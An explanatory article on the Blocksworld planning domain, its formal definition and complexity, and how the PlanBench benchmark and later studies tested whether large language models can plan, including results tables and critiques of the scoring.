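# Testing whether language models can plan: Blocksworld, PlanBench and planning as graph path-finding

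## Blocksworld and the classical planning problem

Blocksworld is a small artificial domain that AI researchers use to study planning. It consists of a table, some blocks of equal size and a robot hand that holds one block at a time. The task is to find a sequence of actions that turns a given arrangement of the blocks into another that has been described. For most of Blocksworld's history, researchers used search programs written for planning to attempt these problems. More recently they have given the same problems to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from text to predict the next word or word fragment. The benchmark *PlanBench* (2022) presents Blocksworld problems in plain English and tests whether a model can produce a plan. Its results have contributed to a long debate over whether language models can plan at all. Interpreting them requires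 knowing what a planning problem is and how hard Blocksworld is.

### States, actions and plans

A classical planning problem consists of a known start state, a goal and a set of actions with fixed effects, and its solution is a sequence of actions. "Classical" refers to the simplifying assumptions that nothing happens by chance, nothing is hidden, and only actions change the world.

The standard way to write such problems down goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971. A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". Every fact in the set is true and every fact missing from it is false. An action has three parts, each of them also a set of facts:

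- its preconditions, which must all be true before the action can happen;
- its add effects, which become true when it happens;
- its delete effects, which stop being true.

If s is the current state and a is an action, then a can happen only when pre(a) ⊆ s, and the state that follows is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

Applying an action removes some facts from the current state and then adds others. All other facts stay the same. The goal is also a set of facts, but it usually describes only part of a state. For example, the goal "A is on B" doesn't specify where the other blocks end up.

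A valid plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and whose last state contains every goal fact. An optimal plan is a valid plan of the lowest possible cost, which usually means the fewest actions. Much of what follows turns on the gap between the two. (One can also draw every state as a point and every legal action as an arrow between points, in which case a plan is a path.)

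### The four actions

Most planning research describes Blocksworld with five kinds of fact: one block is on another, a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it), the hand is holding a block, and the hand is empty. Four actions change these facts. The table is based on *4 Op-blocks world*, a file from the test data of a planning competition in 2000.

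| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up x | x is clear; x is on the table; hand empty | holding x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand empty |
| put down x | holding x | x is on the table; x is clear; hand empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty | holding x; y is clear |
| unstack x from y | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty | holding x; y is clear | x is on y; x is clear; hand empty |

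Picking up and putting down take a block off the table or place it there, while unstacking and stacking take a block off another block or place it there. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* (2018) explains that these are separate actions because plain STRIPS does not allow "or" in a precondition, so the condition "x is on the table or on another block" has to be split across two actions. Some papers instead use a single action, "move", which lifts a block and sets it down elsewhere. One move corresponds to two of the four actions, so the same plan can be twice as long in one paper as in another.

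Planning researchers write domains like this one in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues devised in 1998 so that different planners could compete on the same problems. Here is the unstack action in PDDL, with a comment after each semicolon:

```
(:action unstack                     ; the name of the action
  :parameters (?top ?under)          ; it involves two blocks
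  :precondition (and                 ; all of these must hold first:
      (handempty)                    ;   the hand holds nothing
      (clear ?top)                   ;   nothing sits on the upper block
      (on ?top ?under))              ;   the upper block sits on the lower
  :effect (and                       ; afterwards:
      (holding ?top)                 ;   the hand holds the upper block
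      (clear ?under)                 ;   the lower block has become clear
      (not (handempty))              ;   the hand is no longer empty
      (not (clear ?top))             ;   a block in the hand is not clear
      (not (on ?top ?under))))       ;   the two blocks have come apart
```

A question mark introduces a variable, so this one definition covers every pair of blocks. Effects that begin with "not" are delete effects, and the rest are add effects. With three blocks, the four definitions expand into 18 concrete actions: three ways to pick up, three to put down, six to stack and six to unstack. Only a few of them are legal in any state.

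PDDL separates the domain, which defines the kinds of fact and the actions, from the problem, which lists the blocks, the start state and the goal. One Blocksworld domain file therefore works for any number of problems. A classical planner, a search program that solves problems written in PDDL, can read the file without any built-in knowledge of blocks. *PlanBench* gives a language model the same preconditions in English, including that the hand must be empty before it can pick up or unstack anything.

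### The Sussman anomaly

A problem with three blocks shows why planning is more than achieving goals one at a time. C sits on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and the obvious method is to achieve one of these conditions and then the other.

If the planner starts with "A is on B", the hand must first unstack C from A and put it down, then pick up A and stack it on B. B now has to go onto C, but A is on top of it. The hand can free B only by taking A off again, which deletes the fact that the first four actions established.

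Starting with "B is on C" works no better. B and C are both clear, so the hand picks up B and stacks it on C in two actions. This leaves B on C on A, but A has to move next. Reaching it means taking B off C, which undoes the part of the goal already achieved.

A program that carried on regardless, redoing each part whenever it broke, would reach the goal in the end. Counting the actions by hand gives ten if it starts with A on B and fourteen if it starts with B on C. The shortest plan has six:

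| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | C on A; A and B on the table |
| 1 | unstack C from A | C in the hand; A and B on the table |
| 2 | put down C | A, B and C all on the table |
| 3 | pick up B | B in the hand; A and C on the table |
| 4 | stack B on C | B on C; A and C on the table |
| 5 | pick up A | A in the hand; B on C |
| 6 | stack A on B | A on B on C |

Steps 1 and 2 clear A so that it can later be moved onto B. Steps 3 and 4 achieve "B is on C", and steps 5 and 6 then achieve "A is on B". The plan interleaves work on the two parts of the goal, so a method that completes one part before starting the other cannot find it. No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions.

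The problem is named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on a program called HACKER at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, Sussman (1973) describes how HACKER kept a library of procedures for types of problem it had met and wrote a new one when none of them applied. Allen Brown proposed the three-block puzzle, and Sussman popularised it. Tate (1975) traced the trouble to STRIPS's reliance on what Sussman called a linear assumption, that separate goals can be achieved one after another, for instance in the order given. Both STRIPS and HACKER could reverse the order, but that helps only where some order avoids the conflict, and in this puzzle neither order does.

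### Where the domain came from and why it lasted

Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, also at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a well-known early blocks program that dealt mainly with language. It held typed conversations about a simulated table of objects and moved them on request. The objects included pyramids and blocks of several sizes and colours. Planning researchers dropped nearly all of that and kept identical cubes and a table with room for all of them.

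The stripped-down version became the standard example of the field. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little direct practical use and attribute its popularity since the 1960s to its clarity and simplicity. They began a research project on the domain in 1994. They argued that somebody has to find out why planning problems are hard and which features sometimes make them manageable, and that an artificial domain allows both theorems and controlled experiments on that question. In *Selected papers on planning*, they summarise a 2001 article on toy domains. They say these domains had fallen into disrepute largely because researchers understood them superficially and so ran poor experiments on them. The article supplied methods for generating random problems and examined how easy and hard ones are distributed.

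That criticism still applies to some extent to tests of language models, because an experimenter who does not know what makes a Blocksworld problem easy or hard cannot say what a score on a set of these problems measures.

### How hard it is

Finding a valid plan is easy. A planner can put all the blocks on the table, then build each goal tower from the bottom up. This works for any solvable problem, and a problem is solvable whenever its goal describes a physically possible arrangement of existing blocks. Gupta and Nau (1992) note in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that this method needs at most 2m moves for m blocks, or 4m of the four standard actions, and that the time to compute the plan grows in proportion to the size of the problem.

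The recipe fits in one sentence, yet it solves the Sussman anomaly, which defeated the planners of the early 1970s. After the first two actions of the six-action plan, all three blocks are on the table, and the remaining four actions build the tower from the bottom. In this case the recipe also yields the shortest plan.

The recipe of taking every tower apart and then building the goal can take more than twice the minimum number of moves, although *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) repeats the common statement that it never does. Suppose nine blocks of a ten-block tower already stand in the right order and the tenth lies on the table. One move finishes the tower, whereas taking it apart and rebuilding it takes seventeen. The bound does hold for a version that leaves a block alone if it and everything beneath it are already in place. If q of the m blocks are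 in place at the start, every plan has to move the other m − q at least once. This version moves each of those at most twice, so its plan has at most 2(m − q) moves.

Finding the shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau proved this, which means that no method can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P equals NP. Researchers had valued Blocksworld for conflicts like the one in the Sussman anomaly, where achieving one goal undoes another. Surprisingly, Gupta and Nau found that those conflicts are easy to handle and that the difficulty comes from what they call deadlocks.

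The simplest kind to picture has A on C and B on D, with a goal of A on D and B on C. A cannot go to its place because B is sitting there, and B cannot go to its place because A is. One of them has to wait on the table, which costs an extra move, and here it makes no difference which. In a larger problem the deadlocks overlap, a single well-chosen move can break several, and the planner has to find the smallest set of extra moves that breaks them all. The length of an optimal plan, counted in moves, is exactly

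m − q + r,

where r is the smallest number of such extra moves. Counting m and q is easy, so the whole difficulty sits in r. To prove the result, Gupta and Nau showed how to translate a known hard problem into Blocksworld: given a network of one-way arrows, find the fewest arrows whose removal leaves no loops. Each loop becomes a deadlock.

One of their examples shows that choosing the move that breaks the most deadlocks can make a plan longer than necessary. The example contains six deadlocks. Moving a block called j to the table breaks three of them, while moving a, d or g breaks only two. But every plan that puts j on the table needs at least 16 moves, and the problem can be solved in 15. Blocks a, d and g must all go to the table anyway, because each is in a deadlock that involves no other block, and moving them also breaks the three deadlocks involving j.

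When there are no deadlocks, repeatedly moving any clear block that can go straight to its final place gives an optimal plan. In the Sussman anomaly, this means moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. When deadlocks occur and no block can go straight to its final place, Gupta and Nau's procedure moves an arbitrary stuck block to the table. The plan may then be longer than necessary, but never more than twice the optimal length.

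In practice the loss is smaller than that. Slaney and Thiébaux showed in 1996 that several near-optimal methods run in time proportional to the number of blocks, and their programs solved problems with ten thousand blocks in a second. On large random problems, the plans averaged well under twice the optimal length. They conjectured that as the number of blocks grows, the simplest of these methods might do as well on average as an optimal planner. The *Blocks World* section of *Planning by Rewriting* (2001) cites their measurements for the unstack-and-rebuild method, whose plans are about 1.22 times the optimal length for problems of up to 100 blocks. Optimal plans can often be found too, since NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. A program that Slaney and Thiébaux distribute finds them for up to about 150 blocks.

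All of these methods use knowledge of blocks. A general planner given only the PDDL description could struggle, at least around 2000. *Planning by Rewriting* ran one such planner, IPP, on 25 random problems at each of several sizes, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. At 20 blocks, IPP solved 11 of the 25, each in under 100 seconds, and ran out of time on the other 14. It solved no larger problems, while the recipe kept producing valid plans up to 100 blocks, the largest size tested.

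How easy it is to find a valid plan depends on the details of the domain. Gupta and Nau found that it stays easy when the table can hold only a limited number of blocks, although the planner then needs a different method. It also stays easy when blocks differ in size and a larger block may not rest on a smaller one. Combining the two restrictions makes planning difficult, because the combined version contains the Towers of Hanoi, the puzzle of moving a pile of discs between three pegs. With p discs, the shortest solution has 2^p − 1 moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves and twenty take more than a million, so even writing the plan out becomes impractical. Planning in general is harder than finding short Blocksworld plans. *Photo-Realistic Blocksworld Dataset* notes that problems whose actions have delete effects are PSPACE-complete as a class, a level of difficulty that computer scientists believe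 lies above NP.

### Valid plans without search

A system that has learned the unstack-and-rebuild recipe can therefore produce a valid plan for any solvable Blocksworld problem without comparing alternatives, looking ahead or backing out of a mistake. So a correct plan on its own is weak evidence that the system searched for it. The recipe is also short, and *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (2024) tested GPT-4 with the recipe in its prompt.

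A wrong answer is easier to interpret than a correct one. If the system understood the question, a wrong answer shows that it failed at something easier than search, because it could have solved the problem by following the recipe. The recipe still takes some care, since the system has to work out which block forms the base of each tower and track which blocks are clear after every action, without a mistake, for as many as 4m actions.

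Requiring the shortest plan makes the test harder, but less so than the term "NP-hard" suggests. On any problem without deadlocks, moving each block straight to its place gives an optimal plan, again with no search. The system faces a choice that no known fast rule always gets right only when several deadlocks overlap.

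## What PlanBench asks and how it scores answers

*PlanBench* contains about 26,250 prompts, along with programs that generate such prompts and check the answers. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, most of them at Arizona State University, released a first version in June 2022 and a much larger one in 2023.

### Why the problems are formal

At the time, most claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks such as organising a wedding or moving things around a kitchen. The web is full of wedding plans, so a model may produce a good one by recalling and adapting what it has read. The main reason *PlanBench* gives for using formal domains is that it is hard to tell planning from retrieval on such common-sense tasks.

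Everyday plans are also hard to grade. In a companion study, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues point out that people rarely carry out such plans, so readers tend to accept them if they sound plausible. They divide planning into knowing which actions exist and what they do, and choosing and ordering actions to reach the goal without one undoing what another needs. In their view, most reported successes tested only the knowledge of actions. In a formal domain, the prompt supplies that knowledge, and the model has to choose and order the actions.

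They also distrust tests in which a person keeps pointing out mistakes until the plan works, since the person may be doing the planning. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it.

A model could still rely on recall in a formal domain. Researchers have written about Blocksworld for decades, and the web text used to train models probably includes many solved examples. If new problems are generated at random, a model is unlikely to be able to copy a whole solution, but it can still use what it learned about blocks in training. The obfuscated versions described below are meant to address this.

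### From a PDDL file to a verdict

Each plan-generation problem goes through the same steps:

1. A generator creates a random start state and goal in PDDL. For Blocksworld, the researchers took a generator from the International Planning Competition, the contest for which PDDL was designed.
2. A classical planner called Fast Downward solves the problem, which gives a reference plan.
3. A translator turns the problem into English. It has one fixed sentence pattern for each kind of fact and action and strings the results together.
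4. The prompt describes the domain, shows one solved example and then states the new problem. Researchers call this a one-shot prompt because it contains one example.
5. The model writes a plan with one action per line. An extraction program turns each line back into PDDL, either by matching the sentence patterns or by reading the verb as the action and the nouns as the blocks.
6. A program called VAL checks the plan.

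If the extraction program cannot find a plan in an answer, the answer counts as wrong. This rule was new in 2023. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), which presented the first version of the benchmark, left such answers out of the evaluation, which favors a model that often writes answers the program can't read.

VAL came out of the planning competitions. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, explain that the third competition began with an exact definition of what its version of PDDL meant. Once the planning community agreed on what a valid plan was, a program could check the more than 5,000 plans that the entrants produced. *PlanBench* cites a later paper on the tool, *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004), which also covers continuous effects, where a quantity changes gradually. Blocksworld has no such effects, so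 checking its plans is simple. The validator works through the actions in order and rejects the plan if a precondition fails or a goal fact is missing at the end.

VAL does not compare the model's plan with the reference plan, so any valid plan passes, however roundabout.

### One problem in full

One prompt in *PlanBench* begins in the voice of someone playing with blocks. It lists the four actions and the rules for using them, then gives a solved example in which the blue block starts on the orange block and the goal is to have orange on blue. In the new problem that follows, red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and blue and orange are on the table. The goal is to have orange on red.

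| Step | GPT-4's plan | Reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack yellow from orange | unstack yellow from orange |
| 2 | put down yellow | put down yellow |
| 3 | unstack red from blue | pick up orange |
| 4 | put down red | stack orange on red |
| 5 | pick up orange | |
| 6 | stack orange on red | |

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, did not need to take red off blue, because red was already clear and the goal does not specify what red stands on. Its plan is the one the unstack-and-rebuild recipe would produce. All six actions are legal and orange ends up on red, so the plan passes. When a second prompt asked for the quickest plan, GPT-4 gave the same six actions and correctly added up their total time, but failed because four actions are enough.

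GPT-3 found the four-action plan for this problem in the 2022 tests, though it solved only 3 of the 500 problems overall. It probably succeeded here because the solved example has the same sequence of actions: unstack one block, put it down, pick up another, stack it. A model could get this problem right by copying that sequence and changing the colours.

### The eight tasks

Only two of the eight tasks require the model to solve an ordinary planning problem from scratch. In plan generation, the model can give any valid plan. In cost-optimal planning, each action takes a set amount of time, and the model must find a plan that takes as little time as possible. Every Blocksworld action takes one minute, so the quickest plan is the one with the fewest actions.

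*PlanBench* calls the other six simpler auxiliary tasks. Each isolates an ability that planning might use, and the orange-on-red problem can illustrate most of them.

- **Plan verification** tests whether a model can recognise a faulty plan. Suppose the plan stops after picking up orange. The model must answer that the plan is invalid and name the unmet goal, orange on red. If a plan contains an illegal action, the model must name the first such action and at least one precondition that fails. The prompt includes three examples instead of one: a valid plan, a plan that misses the goal and a plan that cannot be carried out.
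- **Reasoning about plan execution** tests whether a model can track changes. The model reads a start state and a legal sequence of actions, such as unstacking yellow from orange, and lists every fact that is true afterwards.
- **Robustness to goal reformulation** tests whether a model recognises a goal it has just seen. The example and the new problem have the same start state and essentially the same goal. The wording changes in one of three ways: the goal facts appear in a different order, a full description of the final state shrinks to a few facts, or a few facts grow into a full description.
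- **Plan reuse** asks for a plan that consists of the opening steps of the example. Here the new goal might be the arrangement after yellow has gone onto the table, which takes the first two actions.
- **Replanning** interrupts a plan. The hand is holding a block when, unexpectedly, the block turns up on top of some other clear block. The model has to continue from there. In the orange-on-red problem, orange happens to land on red, so the goal is already met and the right answer is to do nothing.
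- **Plan generalisation** tests whether a model can pick up a procedure from an example. A fixed program with a loop generates the example plan, and the same program would solve the new problem. In Blocksworld the program builds a tower by adding one clear block after another.

### The problem set

The main Blocksworld set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. Plan generalisation has its own set of 500 problems, some with more than five blocks. One printed example uses eight blocks, and the problem after it uses seven.

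With five blocks, no problem in the main set needs a plan longer than 16 actions. At least one block is on the table at the start and at least one at the end, so taking everything apart needs at most four moves and building the goal needs at most four more. Each of these eight moves takes two actions. These are small problems by the standards of planning research.

*PlanBench* also includes 285 problems from Logistics, another competition domain, in which trucks carry packages within a city and aeroplanes carry them between cities. Loading or unloading takes one minute, driving takes two and flying takes five. The example in the printed cost-optimal prompt wrongly gives a total of four minutes for a plan with two flights, one loading and one unloading. The correct total is twelve, so a model that followed this example would learn to count actions instead of minutes.

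### Changing the names

An obfuscated domain keeps the structure of a planning problem and changes the words. *PlanBench* does this in two ways. One version replaces the names with misleading English words, and the other replaces them with random strings of letters and digits. These are the substitutions in the misleading version of Mystery Blocksworld:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
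| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| clear | province |
| on the table | planet |
| hand empty | harmony |
| holding | pain |
| on | craves |

Coloured blocks become "object a", "object b" and so on. If red, blue, orange and yellow become a, b, c and d, then in the start state a craves b and d craves c, and the goal is that c craves a. The shortest plan has the same four steps as before: feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a.

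Renaming does not affect a classical planner, because the planner never uses the meaning of a name. It checks whether an action's preconditions match facts in the current state, and consistent renaming preserves every match. The two versions have the same states, legal actions and plans, apart from the labels. Valmeekam and colleagues trace the idea to Drew McDermott, who included renamed domains in the 1998 planning competition to check that no entrant relied on built-in knowledge of a particular domain.

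The ordinary and Mystery prompts in English differ in more than the names they use. The ordinary prompt describes the rules in everyday sentences and leaves some effects to common sense. For example, it doesn't state outright that a block leaves the table when the hand picks it up. The Mystery prompt lists every precondition and effect of each action. It is more complete and more mechanical in style, so vocabulary alone doesn't account for a difference in score between the two prompts.

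### The 2023 results

The first full set of scores covers GPT-4 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Both models are now several generations old. The researchers ran them at temperature zero, so each model always chose the most likely next token. The scores below are for ordinary Blocksworld.

| Task | GPT-4 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | 34.3% | 6.8% |
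| Cost-optimal planning | 33% | 5.8% |
| Plan verification | 58.6% | 12% |
| Reasoning about plan execution | 31.8% | 0.6% |
| Replanning | 48.1% | 6.6% |
| Plan generalisation | 28.2% | 9.8% |
| Plan reuse | 65.3% | 17% |
| Goal reformulation: facts reordered | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation: full goal to partial | 87% | 77.8% |
| Goal reformulation: partial goal to full | 58% | 60.5% |

People did better at plan generation. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 50 participants one problem each from the same 600, with the same description of the domain and a solved example. Thirty-nine participants (78%) produced a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although participants had not been asked for optimal plans.

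The models scored highest on goal reformulation, where they only have to repeat the example plan in the prompt, as Valmeekam and colleagues noted in the 2022 version. InstructGPT did about as well as GPT-4 on two of the three variants, though it solved a fifth as many new problems. These variants seem to measure how readily a model copies more than how well it plans. GPT-4 did not always copy. When it was shown the four-action plan for putting the orange block on the red one and then given the identical problem, it wrote a six-action plan instead.

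GPT-4 scored higher on replanning than on plan generation, although replanning looks harder. This may be partly because the prompt already includes a valid plan for the original problem, and because the interruption comes after some of the work is done.

GPT-4, however, did slightly worse at reasoning about plan execution than at plan generation, even though following a given list of legal actions should be easier than finding one. The scoring probably explains some of this, since the model has to list the whole resulting state correctly, while a plan can pass without the model ever writing down a state. In one answer, GPT-4 listed all six facts that were true after unstacking the yellow block from the orange one, but the answer failed because it also said the blue block was clear when the red block was still on it.

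GPT-4 solved 198 problems when asked for the shortest plan, only slightly fewer than the 206 it solved when asked for any valid plan. The problems have at most five blocks, so they can contain few of the overlapping deadlocks that make optimal planning hard. The two figures come from different prompts, so we can't tell from them how many of the 206 valid plans were optimal.

The wording of the problem affected GPT-4's score more than a solved example did. In the companion study, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 problems without an example and about as many with one. When the prompt used PDDL instead of English, it solved 106 without an example and 75 with one. It scored 4.3% on the misleading version of Mystery Blocksworld, and this drop became central to the argument that language models cannot plan.

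Two examples in the appendix of *PlanBench* cast some doubt on the figures for plan reuse and for the change from a partial goal to a full one. In both, the goal includes having the red block on the blue block, but GPT-4's plan takes the red block off the blue one and leaves it on the table. Both plans therefore fail, and VAL should have rejected them, yet the appendix labels them successes. The labels may be misprints, or the scoring may have used the wrong goal for these tests, in which case the published scores are too high.

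### What pass or fail leaves out

PlanBench marks each plan as pass or fail, so a plan that goes wrong only at the last step gets the same mark as nonsense. In one plan-generalisation problem, seven blocks start on the table and the goal is to stack them in a single tower. GPT-4 wrote the same twelve actions as the reference plan, but in a different order. It stacked the blue block on the silver one early on and later tried to pick up the silver block, which was no longer clear. GPT-4 chose the right block to go under each of the others but did not build from the bottom, and a pass-or-fail score records neither fact.

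Valmeekam and colleagues regraded GPT-4's plans under looser rules to look for near misses. They first ignored delete effects, so that no action could undo the effect of another. They also tried ignoring preconditions, so that any action was legal at any time. With both relaxed, a plan fails only if some goal fact was false at the start and no action in the plan makes it true. About 39% of the plans still failed. Since about 34% were valid under the normal rules, roughly a quarter of the plans contained the actions needed to achieve every part of the goal but broke a rule or undid something they had achieved. These are ordering failures, which the benchmark was designed to test.

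Strict scoring also penalises long plans. If a model got each action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 81% of four-action plans and 44% of sixteen-action plans. But *PlanBench* reports that GPT-4's success rate was not necessarily higher on problems with shorter optimal plans, so occasional independent errors are unlikely to explain most of its failures.

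The researchers knew all-or-nothing scoring was crude. In 2022 they planned to add a measure of partial correctness, and the 2023 paper still lists one as a possible improvement.

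## The argument that language models cannot plan

Several of the researchers behind *PlanBench* argue that language models cannot plan by themselves. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, give the fullest statement of this view. Other researchers have replied with experiments in which models solve most Blocksworld problems. The two sides partly talk past each other, because "can plan" may mean any of four things:

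- a model produces valid plans, by whatever means;
- it finds them by search or lookahead, comparing actions according to where they lead;
- it can plan in any domain that someone describes to it, including an unfamiliar one;
- it needs no outside checker to reject its bad plans.

A model can meet one of these standards and fail the rest. If it has memorised the unstack-and-rebuild recipe, it can produce valid Blocksworld plans without searching but fail in every other domain. A model that guesses badly can still produce a valid plan if a program such as VAL rejects the invalid guesses.

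Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found statistical signs that planning is not a single ability. They gave eleven open models, none larger than 27 billion parameters, 1,040 questions about planning problems. The questions were of eight kinds, such as which actions are legal now and whether a fact can ever become true. A formula with two abilities predicted the results better than a formula with one:

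p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ converts each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Since the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

One ability, identifying what a single action requires and changes, improved with model size and with written-out reasoning. The other, identifying which facts the actions can ever bring about and which facts every valid plan must make true along the way, hardly improved. In small models, at least, the first ability can apparently improve without the second.

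Kambhampati and colleagues rest their argument on four findings:

1. Models fail on most new planning problems, even simple ones.
2. Their scores collapse when only the names change.
3. Worked examples in the prompt help only with closely similar problems.
4. Models do not reliably check their own plans.

Researchers who argue that language models cannot plan conclude that the models do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they recall and adapt plans that resemble those in their training data rather than working a plan out from the rules. This claim is about how models arrive at plans, but most of the experiments measure whether the plans are valid. The argument therefore depends on whether retrieval explains the failures better than other explanations do. Nearly all the experiments date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that answered without long reasoning.

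### Failure on new problems

In their 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues reported an average success rate of about 12% for GPT-4, the best model they tested. The figure matches the mean of eight scores, from ordinary Blocksworld, Logistics and two obfuscated versions of Blocksworld called Mystery Blocksworld, each tested with and without a solved example in the prompt. Without the four Mystery Blocksworld scores, the mean is about 23%. On Logistics, GPT-4 solved 14% of the problems with an example and 7.5% without.

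Older models did worse. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, solved 6% of the Blocksworld problems with an example and 1% without one. Valmeekam and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. After training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems, GPT-3 solved 122 of the 600 test problems, up from 6 problems before. The researchers described the effect of fine-tuning as limited.

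The human score of 78% comes from only 50 people, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Even the bottom of that range is far above GPT-4's score. In a second study, 48 people saw a plan suggested by GPT-4 and 49 worked without one. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, time or mental effort.

These results bear on whether models produce valid plans without a checker. They show little about search, which Blocksworld problems do not require.

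The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Kambhampati and colleagues gave the *PlanBench* problems in English to newer models, with these results:

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.2% | 23.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 28.3% | 0% | 0.8% |
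| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 48.2% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.2% | 12.7% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 0.5% | 11.3% | 0% | 0.4% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, adding a solved example lowered the scores of four models by 7 to 21 points. It's hard to see why an example would make a model worse at planning, so some failures probably come from how the model reads the prompt or formats its answer.

In *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 35% of problems with three to seven blocks when the prompt contained one example and 48% when it contained 40. GPT-4 Turbo solved almost none with one example and 43% with 200. Results also depended on the format of the problem. On *PlanBench*'s three-block problems, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 30% in English and 60% in PDDL, whereas GPT-4 had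 done much better in English than in PDDL.

Their fine-tuning results are harder to reconcile with the claim that models fail on new problems. They trained a small model, Gemini 1.0 S, on optimal plans from a classical planner. The training set for three to seven blocks had 25,500 problems, many more than GPT-3 had received. The model then solved 96% of new problems of the same sizes. So a language model can produce valid Blocksworld plans by itself, given enough training on Blocksworld. These results don't show whether it can do so in a domain it knows only from a description.

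### Changing only the names

Renaming tests that because the prompt still contains all the rules, but the words no longer hint at them. Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced 210 correct plans out of 600 on ordinary Blocksworld, one on the version with misleading names and none on the version with random strings. Claude 3 Opus, the best model in the table, fell from 356 to none. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that GPT-4's correct plans probably came from pattern matching, since reasoning from the rules should still work when the names change.

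One reply is that people rely on names as well. From the word "stack", a reader knows that one block ends up on top of another and that the lower block is no longer free. Someone who reads that "object a craves object b" has to keep looking up what follows from it. People would probably do worse on Mystery Blocksworld too, but participants in the 2023 study saw only the ordinary version, so the study has no human score for Mystery Blocksworld.

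This reply explains why performance dropped better than why it dropped to nearly zero. The prompt lists every precondition and effect, and a patient person with pencil and paper could apply them mechanically. The misleading meanings also seem unlikely to have caused most of the drop. Given one example, GPT-4 solved only 12 problems in the version with random strings, which have no meaning, compared with 26 in the misleading version. GPT-4 probably did worse because it lost the helpful words, though long random strings may also be harder for a model to copy and keep apart.

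The collapse is therefore good evidence that these models lacked a general ability to plan in whatever domain was described to them. It is weaker evidence of how they produced plans in ordinary Blocksworld. A model that recalled whole plans would fail after the renaming, but so would a model that had learned a general method, such as clearing a block before moving it, only in terms of blocks and tables. The second model would have a real procedure for Blocksworld but would fail to apply it under the new names.

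Better prompts raised the Mystery scores, but not close to the ordinary ones. When the example in the prompt spelled out the state before and after each action, GPT-4 solved 54 of the 600 misleading problems instead of 26. A doubling on 600 problems is unlikely to be chance, though Valmeekam and colleagues say the change did not significantly improve performance. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind study, reports that an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 22% of the Mystery problems and 50% of the ordinary ones when given sixteen solved examples.

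### Learning a method from worked examples

If models can follow a procedure in the prompt, they should be able to apply it to larger problems of the same kind. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* tests this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include the reasoning steps that lead to the answer.

The main test uses about the easiest problems Blocksworld offers. All the blocks start on the table, and the goal is one tower in a given order. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The 261 problems have between 3 and 20 blocks, while the examples that demonstrate the stacking method show towers of two or three. The prompts range from general advice to a method that works only for this kind of problem:

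| What the prompt adds | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| examples that justify each action from the rules | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| the unstack-and-rebuild recipe | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| a method for stacking blocks from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

*Chain of Thoughtlessness* concludes that only the most specific method comes close to the largest improvement, but the table doesn't support this. The unstack-and-rebuild recipe can solve any Blocksworld problem, and GPT-4 did almost as well with it as with the narrower method, while Claude 3 Opus did better with it.

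The effect of tower height is stronger evidence for the premise. With every prompt, accuracy fell steeply as towers grew taller than those in the examples, although the same method works at any height. A person who understood the method would occasionally make mistakes on a tall tower but would still follow it.

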